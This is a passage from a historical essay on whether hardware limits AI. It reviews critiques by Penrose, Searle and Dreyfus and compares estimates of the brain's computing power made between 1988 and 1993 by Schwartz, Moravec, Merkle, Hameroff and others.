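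Penrose argued that because a mathematician's brain is a physical object, a computer that could simulate everything that happens in it could also reproduce the mathematician's judgements. Since he believed no computer could reproduce them all, he concluded that something in the brain must be non-computable, meaning that no program could calculate it however long it ran. He thought established physics contained no such process, and expected to find it in a future theory of how the indefinite states of quantum mechanics become definite. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that the process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

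The standard objection is that the mathematician's proof that C_k(k) never stops assumes that A is sound. Mathematicians make mistakes, so a program that captured their real methods might be unsound, and the proof would not apply to it. Or the program might be sound but so complicated that nobody could check it, or even recognise it as a description of their own thinking. In that case mathematicians would know only that if A is sound, C_k(k) never stops. A computer can prove this too, so they would have no advantage over it.

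Penrose anticipated both possibilities. In *Shadows of the Mind* he concluded only that mathematicians do not use a method of calculation that they could know to be sound. He argued that they can correct their mistakes by shared standards, and that natural selection was unlikely to have given people an unknowable program for abstract mathematics, because abstract mathematics was of no use to their ancestors. These arguments may have some force, but they are judgements of plausibility. His case for new physics depends on them, so it is much less certain than Gödel's theorem.

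Faster hardware could not affect Penrose's conclusion. The theorem places no limit on a program's time or memory, so it covers computers far more powerful than any brain. A faster machine would reach the billionth step of C_k(k) sooner, but the computation never ends. Using many processors would not help either, because one processor with enough time and memory can compute anything that many can. Penrose allowed that people might someday build a device that used the non-computable process, though it would not be a computer in the ordinary sense.

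Penrose's claim was bolder than Searle's in one way. Searle accepted that a program might give all the right answers without understanding them, whereas Penrose thought that a computer could not even imitate everything a conscious person does. A machine that matched mathematicians across the whole range of their work would therefore be evidence against Penrose but not against Searle. If the standard objection is correct, Gödel's theorem does not prevent a fallible program from doing mathematics as well as people do, and it makes sense again to ask how much computing power such a program would need.

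### Dreyfus on rules and common sense

Dreyfus had been criticising AI for longer than either of them. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that programs lacked the background knowledge that people never put into words, and the ability to draw on the relevant part of it as circumstances change. A program that works by rules needs a rule for recognising what sort of situation it is in. But that rule will also have exceptions that depend on the circumstances, so the program needs another rule for applying it, and so on. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and practised skills already make some things in a situation stand out as important, so they do not start from neutral facts.

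Unlike Searle, Hubert Dreyfus based much of his case on the record of actual programs. He returned to that record with his brother Stuart, a professor of industrial engineering and operations research, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. They criticised a hypothesis by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI. It held that manipulating symbols by formal rules is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and that any system that does this and is "of sufficient size" could be organised to show such intelligence.

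The Dreyfus brothers' main example was everyday physics, the knowledge of how liquids, solids and other things behave. When researchers tried to write it down as facts and rules, either people needed further common sense to understand the rules, or the formulas became too complicated for anyone to believe that a child had them in mind. The brothers suggested that there might be no theory to write down. A child who plays with water and blocks every day for years may simply learn to recognise typical cases and respond to them in typical ways. If common sense is a skill like this, a program made of explicit rules will leave it out, and adding more rules won't help, although Minsky had once hoped that a few hundred thousand facts might be enough.

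Minsky, a leading defender of machine intelligence, also considered common sense the great obstacle, but he thought researchers could overcome it. He pointed out that a 1961 program by James Slagle solved calculus problems at the level of a college student with only about a hundred facts, while Winograd's program needed about a thousand just to play with children's blocks. Expert knowledge can be deep and narrow, but common sense needs many kinds of knowledge and many ways of combining them. Minsky expected machines to take a long time to become as smart as people because researchers did not yet know enough about common-sense reasoning, an explanation closer to Dreyfus's than to Moravec's.

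According to Churchland and Churchland, many AI researchers regarded the faults Dreyfus had found as temporary, and expected bigger machines and better programs to repair them. The Churchlands thought that events had supported Dreyfus, because by the late 1970s and early 1980s increases in speed and memory were bringing smaller improvements in performance. As researchers gave their programs more knowledge, the programs had more trouble finding the relevant part of it in time. A faster computer would shorten the search, but it would not answer Dreyfus's deeper objection, that no rule can specify in advance what will be relevant.

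The Churchlands' other evidence was that programs for recognising objects took far longer than a real visual system. This puzzled them because signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in the brain, and they concluded that conventional computers had the wrong architecture. A conventional computer does one thing after another, while the brain handles millions of signals at once. Moravec had used much the same evidence to argue that computers were too weak. The two explanations overlap, because a brain with billions of slow neurons working together can perform far more operations per second than a single fast processor. Moravec himself had proposed a network of a million computers in 1976. The Churchlands differed from him in thinking that the brain does not run on rules at all.

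### What a neural network would need

The Churchlands and the Dreyfus brothers were both interested in neural networks as an alternative to symbolic AI. A neural network is a system of simple units that pass signals to one another along connections of different strengths. It learns from examples by adjusting these strengths until it gives the right outputs, so nobody writes rules for the task. Frank Rosenblatt had built early neural networks, called perceptrons, in the 1950s, but by 1970 symbolic AI had almost all the funding and students. Neural networks became popular again in the mid-1980s.

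Seymour Papert, who had written an influential critique of perceptrons with Minsky in 1969, rejected the seemingly obvious explanation that more powerful computers had caused the revival. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) wrote that the influential new demonstrations all ran on small computers and that researchers could easily have done them in 1970. He attributed the revival to a change in intellectual fashion. He was also unimpressed by the results. One network needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn whether two inputs, each either one or zero, were different. Papert warned that networks might perform much worse on problems of realistic size, and that nobody had a theory to show otherwise. If the computation needed grew much faster than the size of the problem, even a brain-scale computer might be too small. Researchers could test this warning, but they would have to train larger networks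 on larger computers to do so.

The Dreyfus brothers welcomed networks because they did not depend on the assumption that every subject has a theory, but doubted that they would generalise as people do. A trained network should treat new inputs correctly if they are of the same type as its examples, but the examples alone do not determine what counts as the same type. Intelligence tests that ask for the next number in a sequence have the same problem. Several answers fit, and people agree on one only because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. A network that gives an unexpected answer may have generalised well by a different standard.

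Designers could deal with this by building the network so that it could learn only certain kinds of generalisation. That works for small, artificial problems, but the designer has then supplied the judgement about what is reasonable, and the network cannot adapt that judgement to situations the designer did not foresee. The brothers wrote in Daedalus that perhaps a network must "share size, architecture, and initial-connection configuration with the human brain" to generalise as people do.

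Brain-like size is therefore one of their conditions, which is the closest any of the three critics came to the hardware argument. It differs from Moravec's version because they raised size only as a possibility, and they wanted it so that the network would resemble the brain. Moravec's estimate is a minimum, so a computer ten times as powerful as the brain would easily meet it, but a network ten times the size of the brain would resemble it no more than one a tenth of the size. Their condition also concerns the number of units and connections, which determines how much memory a simulation needs. A slow computer with enough memory could simulate a network of any size, given enough time.

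The brothers also thought that a network could learn from its own experience, and not merely from examples labelled by a trainer, only if it shared human needs, desires and emotions and had a humanlike body that moved as ours do and could be injured. A body has to react in time to avoid injury, so a network that controlled one would have to run at something like the speed of a brain. Together, the size and speed such a network would need come close to Moravec's requirement, although the brothers did not draw this conclusion and gave no estimate of the computing power involved.

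Even a computer that met the hardware requirement would satisfy only part of Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's list. Someone would still have to find out how the brain's connections are arranged at the start of life, build a body for the machine, and bring it up in a human culture. The brothers thought that building a network sufficiently like the brain might be too hard. When Hubert Dreyfus reissued his book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he treated the rule-based approach as a failure.

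| Critic | Ground of doubt | Is hardware relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Manipulating symbols by rules does not produce understanding | No, even if the computer simulates every neuron |
| Penrose | Mathematical insight depends on non-computable physics | No, because the argument covers computers of any speed |
| Dreyfus, on rule-based programs | Common sense is a skill and may have no theory | Only to the time a program spends searching its knowledge |
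| Dreyfus, on neural networks | A network may not generalise as people do | Perhaps, since brain-like size is one of several possible conditions |

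## 1984–1992: Estimates of how much computing a brain does

The Dreyfus brothers suggested that a neural network might have to be as large as the brain, but did not estimate how much computing it would need. Other contributors to the same 1988 issue of Daedalus did, and more estimates followed over the next five years. The highest estimate was a million times the lowest, mainly because some authors counted everything that happens in a brain, while others counted only the computing needed to get the same results.

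The revival of neural networks was one reason for the new interest. In the mid-1980s, researchers found practical ways to train networks with "hidden" units, which lie between the inputs and the outputs. The most successful was back-propagation, which compares a network's output with the right answer and works backwards to adjust each connection according to its share of the error. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg used it to train NETtalk, a network that turned English spelling into speech sounds. It learned to pronounce a text of about 1,000 words with 95% accuracy, and was 78% accurate on the next 439 words, many of which were new to it. NETtalk had only about 18,000 connections, while a brain has perhaps 10¹⁵. Anyone hoping to build a network as large as the brain needed to know what sort of computer could run it.

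Computer designers were also turning to parallel machines. They had made conventional computers faster by shrinking the circuits, because signals cannot travel faster than light, but dense chips produce a lot of heat and need expensive cooling. David Waltz, who was developing AI programs for one of the new parallel machines, wrote that doubling a conventional computer's power usually more than doubled its cost. Doubling the number of processors in a parallel computer could double its power for less than twice the cost, because the processors share disks and power supplies.

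### The Connection Machine

Waltz's machine was the Connection Machine. W. Daniel Hillis had designed it for his doctoral thesis at MIT, and Thinking Machines Corporation built it. It had up to 65,536 small processors, which usually ran the same program in step, each on its own data. Waltz and his colleague Craig Stanfill used it for medical diagnosis by storing one past patient in each processor. The machine sent a new patient's symptoms to every processor at once, each processor calculated how closely its case matched, and the program proposed a diagnosis from the closest cases. A conventional computer would have had to go through the cases one by one. Waltz thought the Connection Machine was probably the fastest computer in the world, and put its cost per unit of computing at about a twentieth of a conventional supercomputer's.

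Diagnosis suited the machine because the processors did most of their work independently. During a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992, Moravec tried to run a less suitable program on a 4,096-processor CM-2, a model of the Connection Machine. The program used sensor readings to map the surroundings of one of his robots. It had to keep lining up two grids of data in new positions, so the processors spent much of their time waiting for data from one another. Moravec told Hanson that he tried half a dozen versions and never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work out of the machine. His desktop workstation, a Sparc-2, did 20 MIPS, so two workstations would have done as well for much less money and trouble.

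Waltz credited a full Connection Machine with handling 3.6 × 10¹² bits per second. A sixteenth of the processors would handle about 2.3 × 10¹¹, or some 7,000 MIPS if each instruction deals with 32 bits. By this rough estimate, Moravec got less than 1% of what those processors could do. This was only one program, but Moravec said that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories stood mostly idle.

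Hanson had raised the Connection Machine as a possible objection to Moravec's claim that AI researchers worked with about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. If faster machines were available and AI did not leap ahead, a lack of computing power might not have been the problem. The 1992 test is a fair answer for programs like Moravec's. Moravec added that robotics groups had often tried to build cheap special-purpose computers for vision, but needed about five years to get them working, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less. Most real supercomputers were at nuclear weapons laboratories or breaking codes at the National Security Agency.

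### Schwartz's count of synapses

Jacob Schwartz, a professor at New York University's Courant Institute, made the largest of the 1988 estimates. He asked how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the brain neuron by neuron. He assumed 100 billion neurons with about 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁵ synapses. He allowed one byte (eight bits) to record the long-term strength of a synapse and four more to describe its short-term chemical state. About 100 times a second, a neuron then combines 10,000 bytes of input with 40,000 bytes describing its synapses. That is 5 million bytes a second, for which Schwartz allowed 10 million operations:

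10⁷ operations per neuron per second × 10¹¹ neurons = 10¹⁸ operations per second

Schwartz called his figures "exceedingly coarse" and thought that his synapse count alone could be wrong by a factor of about 100. Jack Cowan and David Sharp, writing in the same issue, put the number of neurons at ten billion, a tenth of Schwartz's figure. Schwartz also wrote that a rate of 10¹⁸ might be needed, but that one many orders of magnitude lower might be enough if anyone discovered what the brain's activity logically amounts to.

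Schwartz gave a good reason to expect a lower figure. A growing nerve fibre seems to connect to roughly the right kind of cell in roughly the right place, and about 15% of a newborn mammal's neurons die in early infancy, many apparently because they made the wrong connections. Schwartz doubted that such imprecisely wired tissue could use the most efficient methods of parallel computing, which depend on thousands of pieces of data coming together at exactly the right moments and can be ruined by a single error. Computers can use these methods, so they may need fewer operations than the brain to do the same job.

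Schwartz expected the fastest supercomputers of the next decade to reach no more than about 10¹² operations per second, a millionth of his figure for the brain. This was a good forecast, since the machine Bostrom took as the fastest of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹². Schwartz didn't say when the gap would close. Counting from 1998, it would close in 2018 if speeds doubled every year, or in 2028 if they doubled every 18 months.

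### Waltz's dates and Hillis's doubts about memory

Waltz used Schwartz's figure to estimate when computers would match the brain's power. He estimated that the brain was about 20 million times as powerful as one Connection Machine. A machine cost about $4 million, so $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer, would buy five, and the brain would still be four million times as powerful. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, was aiming for a thousandfold increase in computing power over ten years. At that rate the gap would take 22 years to close, and Waltz gave the date as 2012. The forecast depends heavily on DARPA's target, which amounts to a doubling every year. If computing power doubled every 18 months instead, the gap would close in about 2021.

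Memory would take longer to become affordable. Waltz put the brain's capacity at 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes, which would have cost $20 trillion in 1988. Memory prices had been falling tenfold every five years since 1950, and at that rate the same amount would cost $20 million in another thirty years, around 2017. Waltz attributed his capacity figure to Schwartz, but Schwartz's totals for long-term and short-term storage add up to only about 2 × 10¹⁶ bytes. Schwartz's assumptions, five bytes for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, give just 5 × 10¹⁵ bytes. That much memory would become affordable by about 2013, at nearly the same time as the processors.

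Hillis thought a thinking machine might need far less. In Daedalus, he based his estimate on how quickly people learn. Experiments with random syllables suggested that a person can commit no more than about 100 bits a second to long-term memory. Someone who learned at that rate for sixteen hours a day and never forgot anything would know less than 50 billion bits by the age of twenty. Hillis knew of no evidence that people can keep up more than a few bits a second, and settled on about a billion bits, give or take a factor of 100. That is 125 megabytes, and a single Connection Machine could already hold two gigabytes.

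Schwartz's figure for long-term memory is about 80 million times as large as Hillis's. Schwartz counted the places where a brain could store something, while Hillis counted what people demonstrably learn. He left out everything a person is born with, and he assumed that a machine would store its knowledge as compactly as possible and that people do not keep most of what they see. The eye sends the brain more than a million times as much information as Hillis's limit of 100 bits a second, so his estimate would be much too low if the brain stored even a small part of it.

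Waltz thought brain-scale computing power was necessary for human-level AI but far from sufficient, so neither of his dates was a forecast of when it would arrive. He considered hardware "the easiest part of the overall AI task", and thought that understanding how the mind is organised and writing the software would take until well after 2017. He argued that programmers could not write such a system by hand, because it would be larger than any program yet attempted and adding people to a software project does not speed it up, so the system would have to learn. Even with the right hardware and initial structure, it might need up to twenty years to reach adult competence, as a human being does, and the first attempt would probably not succeed.

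### Moravec's retina estimate

Moravec based his 1976 estimate for the whole brain on how fast neurons can switch. For his book *Mind Children* (1988), he started instead from what the retina does. This layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye detects edges and movement in an image before it sends signals to the brain. Computer vision programs did the same job, so he could work out how much computing it took. By his own later account, the figure was about 10⁹ operations per second. He multiplied this by 10,000, the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina, and got 10¹³, or ten trillion, operations per second for the whole brain.

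This method has the advantage that its figure for the retina is based on working programs. The multiplication is much less certain because it assumes that a neuron deep in the brain does about as much useful work as one in the retina, although brain neurons tend to be much larger. Moravec later scaled up by volume instead, which raised his estimate tenfold.

He expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. In the mid-1970s, he had thought that enough computing power could be available within ten years. He moved the date back mainly because he came to expect less money to be spent. His early date assumed a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, costing a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s, he no longer expected such a project, but thought that an effort like that of the weapons laboratories could produce a suitable supercomputer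 in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s, even this seemed unlikely, so he calculated when an ordinary laboratory could afford the computing power. With a budget of $10,000 instead of $3 billion, computing power per dollar has to double about 18 more times, which takes 27 years at 18 months per doubling. He had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹² to 10¹³ operations per second, but that added only about five years.

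In the mid-1980s, AI researchers still used computers of about 1 MIPS, as they had for decades, but a machine that cost a million dollars in the 1970s cost tens of thousands by then. Moravec's forecast relied on this fall in price continuing for another 35 to 45 years.

### Merkle's energy limit

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, tried to set an upper limit based on how many signals a brain has the energy to send. A brain uses about 25 watts, which he rounded down to 10 watts, or 10 joules per second, because he assumed that some of the energy does no useful computing.

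Next he needed the energy of one signal. Many nerve fibres have a fatty insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and a nerve impulse jumps from gap to gap. The membrane of the fibre stores electrical charge, as a capacitor does. Each passing impulse discharges it, and the cell then has to spend energy to charge it again. The energy in a capacitor is ½CV², where C is its capacitance and V the voltage across it. For one gap and the insulated stretch beside it, Merkle estimated C at 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and V at 0.11 volts:

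½ × (9 × 10⁻¹³) × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per jump

10 ÷ (5 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second

To turn jumps into operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses. People can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second. Each synapse delays a signal by about a thousandth of a second, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. It travels about 100 millimetres from the eye to the back of the brain and beyond. The average distance is therefore about one millimetre, which gives a limit of 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second.

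The energy calculation is sound enough for an estimate of this kind, and Merkle thought it was probably correct to within a factor of ten. His conversion to synapses is weaker because he worked out how many synapses a signal crosses one after another, but a single fibre can also pass the same impulse to many cells along its length. If a fibre does this several times per millimetre, the brain can have more synaptic events than his limit allows.

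Merkle compared the result with two other estimates. For the first, he multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by about 10 impulses per second to get 10¹⁶ operations per second. The second was his own version of the retina estimate. About a million fibres leave the retina, each from a cell that compares the light at the centre of a small patch with the light around it. He assumed that each comparison takes about 100 additions and that each cell makes 100 comparisons a second, which gives 10¹⁰ additions per second for the retina. The brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions per second.

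Merkle noted that this agreed well with Moravec's figure. The agreement is partly luck, because two tenfold differences cancel out. Merkle's estimate of the retina's computing is ten times Moravec's, but a brain with 100 billion neurons would have only 1,000 times as many as the retina, whereas Moravec scaled up from the retina by a factor of 10,000.

Merkle concluded that the brain does between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations per second, and that computers would soon do more. IBM was building a parallel machine, the TF-1, that was supposed to reach 10¹² FLOP/s in 1991. He also predicted that a desktop computer made with mature nanotechnology would do 10²⁵ "gate operations" per second and have the abilities of a billion to a trillion people. That comparison overstates the computer's power, because a gate operation is one of the smallest steps inside a chip. By Schwartz's account, adding two decimal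 digits takes several dozen transistors.

### A bee with the power of a person

Sejnowski and Churchland (1993), in *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience*, gave a figure for a much smaller brain. Terrence Sejnowski, one of the creators of NETtalk, and Patricia Churchland, who had answered Searle three years earlier, credited a honeybee with about 10 teraflops, or 10¹³ FLOP/s. They called this a rough and conservative estimate, and said that the most powerful computers were approaching only 10 gigaflops, a thousandth of it. (They also described 10 teraflops as a thousand gigaflops, but it is ten thousand, so they may have meant a bee a tenth as powerful.)

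Sejnowski and Churchland's estimate for a bee, 10¹³ operations per second, equals Moravec's for a person, although a bee's brain has about a million neurons and a human brain has 100 billion. The two estimates measure different things. The bee estimate works out to 10 million operations per neuron per second, exactly Schwartz's rate, so Sejnowski and Churchland were probably counting events at synapses, as he had. At that rate, a human brain would do 10¹⁸ operations per second. Moravec's estimate for the retina, 10⁹ operations per second for about 100 million neurons, works out to only ten per neuron. By his method, a bee would need about 10⁷ operations per second, less than his Sparc-2 could do.

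### Counting events and matching results

The two methods would both be correct if the brain used a million synaptic operations to do what a good program does in one. This could happen because a program that finds edges only has to give the right output for each point in the image. It doesn't have to track the chemistry of every synapse or copy the spare connections that protect the tissue against damage. Moravec saw similar waste in the CM-2, though only about a hundredfold. Judged by the activity of its parts, that machine would have seemed far more powerful than two workstations.

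In 1998, Anders Sandberg estimated that the cortex produces 10¹⁶ events per second. He divided it into columns of about 100 neurons, estimated that there were 10¹⁴ links between columns, and assumed that each link carried 100 signals a second. Moravec replied that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it", and that a system's structure greatly affects how much useful computing it gets from its switching.

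Another problem with counting events is that the answer depends on how much detail one includes. According to Sejnowski and Churchland, simulating a single neuron realistically meant solving thousands of linked equations in very short time steps, and a powerful workstation needed minutes to reproduce one millisecond of its activity. Two minutes on a 20-MIPS workstation is 2.4 billion instructions. At that rate, simulating one neuron in real time would take 2.4 × 10¹² instructions per second, a quarter of Moravec's estimate for the entire brain, and simulating 100 billion neurons would take more than 10²³. Schwartz's estimate, though 100,000 times Moravec's, is less than a hundred-thousandth of this one.

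Matching results avoids that problem, but it works only where somebody knows what the tissue does. Schwartz wrote that beyond the senses, "we know essentially nothing" about how the brain works. Moravec had to assume that researchers would find equally economical programs for all the other parts. Cowan and Sharp quoted a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann that casts doubt on this assumption. Von Neumann thought the simplest description of how the brain recognises visual similarity might be the pattern of its connections. If so, no shorter program exists for that task, and a computer would have to reproduce the connections more or less as they are. The retina is evidence that economical programs can handle the first stage of seeing, but it is poor evidence about language or planning.

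Counting synaptic events is therefore the better way to estimate how much computing power is needed to copy a brain that nobody understands. Moravec's method is better for an engineer who knows what each part is for and wants to get the same result with as little computing as possible. Carlsmith still treated these as separate methods in his 2020 survey of the estimates.

The table compares the estimates. The figure of 5 × 10¹⁰ for the Connection Machine follows from Waltz's claim that the brain was 20 million times as powerful. This figure is higher than the 1993 one because it counts operations simpler than floating-point operations. Only Waltz and Moravec gave dates. The other dates are calculated by assuming that speeds double every 18 months, starting from 10¹² in 1998 for Schwartz, 10¹² in 1991 for Merkle, and 10¹⁰ in 1993 for Sejnowski and Churchland.

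| Estimate | Method | Brain, operations per second | Fastest computer at the time | Date of hardware parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, 1988 | Arithmetic for every synapse | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2028 |
| Waltz, 1988 | Schwartz's figure | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2012 (memory 2017) |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled up by neurons | 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2020–2030, for $10,000 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Retina, scaled up by neurons | 10¹²–10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁰ (10¹² planned) | 1991–2001 |
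| Merkle, 1989 | Energy per nerve impulse | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁰ (10¹² planned) | 2007 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Synapses × impulses | 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁰ (10¹² planned) | 2011 |
| Sejnowski and Churchland, 1993 | Bee, scaled up by neurons | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 2033 |

Merkle's dates are early because they rely on IBM's planned TF-1 computer. If the best computers of 1993 were only approaching 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, the TF-1 had not reached its planned speed, and all his dates become about 12 years later. Moravec's date is late despite his low estimate because it is for a $10,000 computer rather than the fastest in the world.

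### Critics who blamed design

Cowan, an applied mathematician at the University of Chicago, and Sharp, a physicist at Los Alamos, were working on neural networks themselves, but they wrote in Daedalus that there was "still a very long way to go" before anyone could build a truly intelligent robot. Their main reason was that every successful network depended on a designer who had already analysed the task. NETtalk's creators, for example, decided that it should look at seven characters at a time and chose the set of speech sounds it could produce. The network learned only the strengths of the connections between them. Cowan and Sharp also complained that large, fast memories were expensive and that back-propagation was slow.

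Cowan and Sharp argued that evolution produced the human brain's wiring by trying out alternatives for a billion years. They doubted that researchers could compress this search into a few decades, and expected slow progress until somebody understood how a brain embodies ideas and intentions. A faster computer would help only indirectly, by letting researchers try more designs. Cowan and Sharp welcomed the new networks partly because these made such experiments possible. They also shared Papert's worry about how networks would perform on larger problems.

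George Reeke and Gerald Edelman, biologists at Rockefeller University, had a more basic objection. They agreed that faster computers had improved AI programs, for example by letting chess programs look more moves ahead. But AI researchers assumed that the world comes already divided into objects and categories, so a machine only has to process information about them. Reeke and Edelman believed that each animal has to form its own categories, according to what is useful to it, and keep revising them, so a programmer who supplies the categories has already done the part that takes intelligence. Like Dreyfus, they thought no set of rules could cover every variant of even a routine situation.

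Reeke and Edelman's alternative was a theory of the brain based on natural selection. Before birth, the brain forms many different small groups of neurons, each of which happens to respond to certain patterns. Experience then strengthens the connections of the groups whose responses prove useful. They tested the idea with Darwin III, a computer simulation of a simple creature with a movable eye and a jointed arm. At first the eye moved at random. Whenever a movement brought an object closer to the centre of its vision, the program strengthened the connections that had been active. After practice, the eye jumped to any object that came into view and followed it.

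Reeke and Edelman admitted that an engineer could design a better tracking system, and that Darwin III made mistakes with very large objects. Darwin III did learn without anyone telling it the right movements. But they had built in a preference for seeing over not seeing, and had chosen which image features the simulated neurons could detect. They compared these choices to what evolution gives an animal. The comparison is reasonable, but they still did some of the work they accused programmers of doing.

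Reeke and Edelman, unlike Searle, had no objection to computers as such, since their Darwin III was a computer program. They expected engineers to be able to build practical machines of this kind without waiting for faster hardware, using parallel computers that already existed or soon would.

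## 1987–1993: Neurons as computers, the 1992 workshop and Vinge's forecast

Schwartz made the highest estimate of 1988, but even he counted only the arithmetic of combining signals at synapses. Some biologists and computer scientists thought that much more computing goes on inside each neuron. If they were right, his figure could be far too low, and computers might not match the brain's useful operations per second, a point called hardware parity, for generations.

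### A computer inside each neuron

The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff made the boldest version of this claim several years before he worked with Penrose. In *Ultimate Computing: Biomolecular Consciousness and NanoTechnology*, Hameroff (1987) argued that the basic level of thought lies inside nerve cells, in the cytoskeleton. This network of protein fibres gives a cell its shape, carries materials around inside it and pulls the chromosomes apart when the cell divides. Its most visible parts are microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. A microtubule's wall has 13 sides and is made of 8-nanometre-long units of a protein called tubulin.

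Hameroff's main evidence was that single cells can do complicated things. Amoebas and paramecia find their way around without a nervous system, and a nematode worm manages with about 300 neurons. He thought a neuron with tens of thousands of connections could hardly be as "stupid" as neural-network researchers assumed. He compared them to an early computer scientist who admires the Connection Machine for its 64,000 switches without realising that each "switch" is a whole processor.

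He also proposed a way for microtubules to compute. A tubulin unit can change shape, and its shape might influence its neighbours. This would make a microtubule a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on the current states of the cells around it. Some very simple automata can, in principle, carry out any computation. Steen Rasmussen, Hameroff and others simulated such a system in 1990. According to *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe*, a later account of the theory, each unit in the simulation responded to the electrical influence of its six neighbours, in steps of one nanosecond. Patterns of shapes moved along the tube and produced new patterns when they met. In *Emergent computation in microtubule model networks*, Rasmussen, Karampurwala and colleagues connected several simulated microtubules through other proteins,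 which could also bring in signals from the cell's outer membrane.

The simulations made the idea precise, but they are weak evidence that real microtubules compute, because the researchers chose the rule for the neighbours and the nanosecond steps themselves. McCarthy's remark that almost any model neuron can be a building block for a universal computer also applies to many other things that switch between two states. Hameroff admitted in his book that instruments could not yet follow such small and fast changes, so whether the cytoskeleton could control anything this way was "untested".

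### From tubulin to a figure for the brain

Hameroff started from Moravec's measure of computing power, which counts changes of state. By his account, Moravec's figure for the brain was 40 billion neurons changing state a hundred times a second, or 4 × 10¹² bits per second. (In 1976 Moravec had assumed a thousand changes a second.) Hameroff then estimated that a human brain contains about 10¹⁴ microtubule units, and suggested that each might change state more than a billion times a second:

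10¹⁴ units × 10⁹ changes per second = 10²³ changes per second

This is 25 billion times the figure he took from Moravec.

The number of units is doubtful, and surprisingly it is too low. Spread over 40 billion neurons, 10¹⁴ units come to only 2,500 each, whereas Hameroff wrote elsewhere in the same chapter that a nerve cell contains millions to billions of cytoskeletal units. He had assumed that microtubules lie about 1,000 nanometres apart. At that spacing, each cubic micrometre of a neuron holds a microtubule one micrometre long, with about 1,600 units. If the neurons in a brain have a total volume of half a litre, they contain about 8 × 10¹⁷ units, thousands of times as many as he gave. In the 1990s he used a much larger number, about ten million units in each neuron:

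10⁷ units × 10⁹ changes per second = 10¹⁶ changes per neuron per second

10¹⁶ × 10¹¹ neurons = 10²⁷ changes per second for the brain

The second factor matters more because it depends on the assumption that every change of shape is a step in a computation. Protein molecules in a warm cell are always jiggling, so a billion changes a second may be due only to heat. Moravec's measure has the same weakness.

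An energy limit like Merkle's gives a rough test of these figures. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. If each unit overwrites one bit whenever it changes state, 10²³ changes a second would need at least 300 watts, and the later figure of 10²⁷ would need at least three million. The whole brain uses about 25 watts.

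Hameroff cited Landauer's work for the conclusion that computing need not use up energy, but this holds only for a reversible computer, one that never discards information, so that every step could run backwards. The simulated microtubules overwrote their old states at each step, and nobody has explained how a cell could avoid doing so. The energy limit therefore makes it very unlikely that microtubules perform ordinary computation at anything like the rates Hameroff suggested, though it doesn't rule out much slower computation.

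A neuron's limited output is another reason for doubt. A neuron can fire at most about a thousand times a second. On Hameroff's 1987 figures, its microtubules would go through 2.5 billion changes of state each time it fires or doesn't. This is possible, since a computer may well perform billions of operations to reach a yes or no, but somebody would have to show that the changes in the microtubules affect when the neuron fires.

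### Conrad on evolution and programming

Michael Conrad, a computer scientist at Wayne State University, also believed that protein molecules compute, but he was less interested in their number. He pointed out that a single protein responds to many conditions at once, such as temperature, acidity, voltage and the molecules attached to it, and combines their effects into one change of shape. An ordinary computer would need many steps to work out the same result.

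In *The brain-machine disanalogy* (1989), Conrad argued that the most important difference between brains and computers is that brains can evolve and computers can be programmed. Evolution works by small random changes, most of which must leave the organism alive. A small change to a protein usually alters its shape only slightly and leaves it able to do something useful, whereas a random change to a program usually breaks it. A programmer could make a computer imitate materials that change gradually, but Conrad thought this would leave too little computing power for humanlike thought. He also argued that evolution can exploit any physical effect that helps, including ones nobody has thought of simulating.

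Conrad's objection is a kind of hardware argument. He accepted that people might build machines with abilities like the brain's if they gave up programmability, and he objected to programmable computers because they waste resources. A much later chapter, *Conformation-Based Computing* (Conrad and Zauner, 2003), was more ambitious. It aimed to show that molecular computing allows a kind of information processing "inaccessible to programmable machines". If "inaccessible" means that no programmable machine of any size could do it, this claim needs a much stronger argument than the claim of inefficiency does, because a large enough computer can simulate any molecule whose behaviour follows computable laws.

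Moravec's own numbers support the claim about waste. By his 1976 figures, rewiring a PDP-10 for each task, instead of running ordinary programs on it, would have provided 100,000 times as much computing power.

Neural networks weaken the other half of Conrad's argument. A small change in the strength of one connection usually changes a network's output only slightly, and back-propagation relies on this to improve the network step by step. These networks run on ordinary programmable computers, so they can change gradually without simulating proteins, though Conrad could still say they do so less efficiently than a brain.

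### Quantum effects in microtubules

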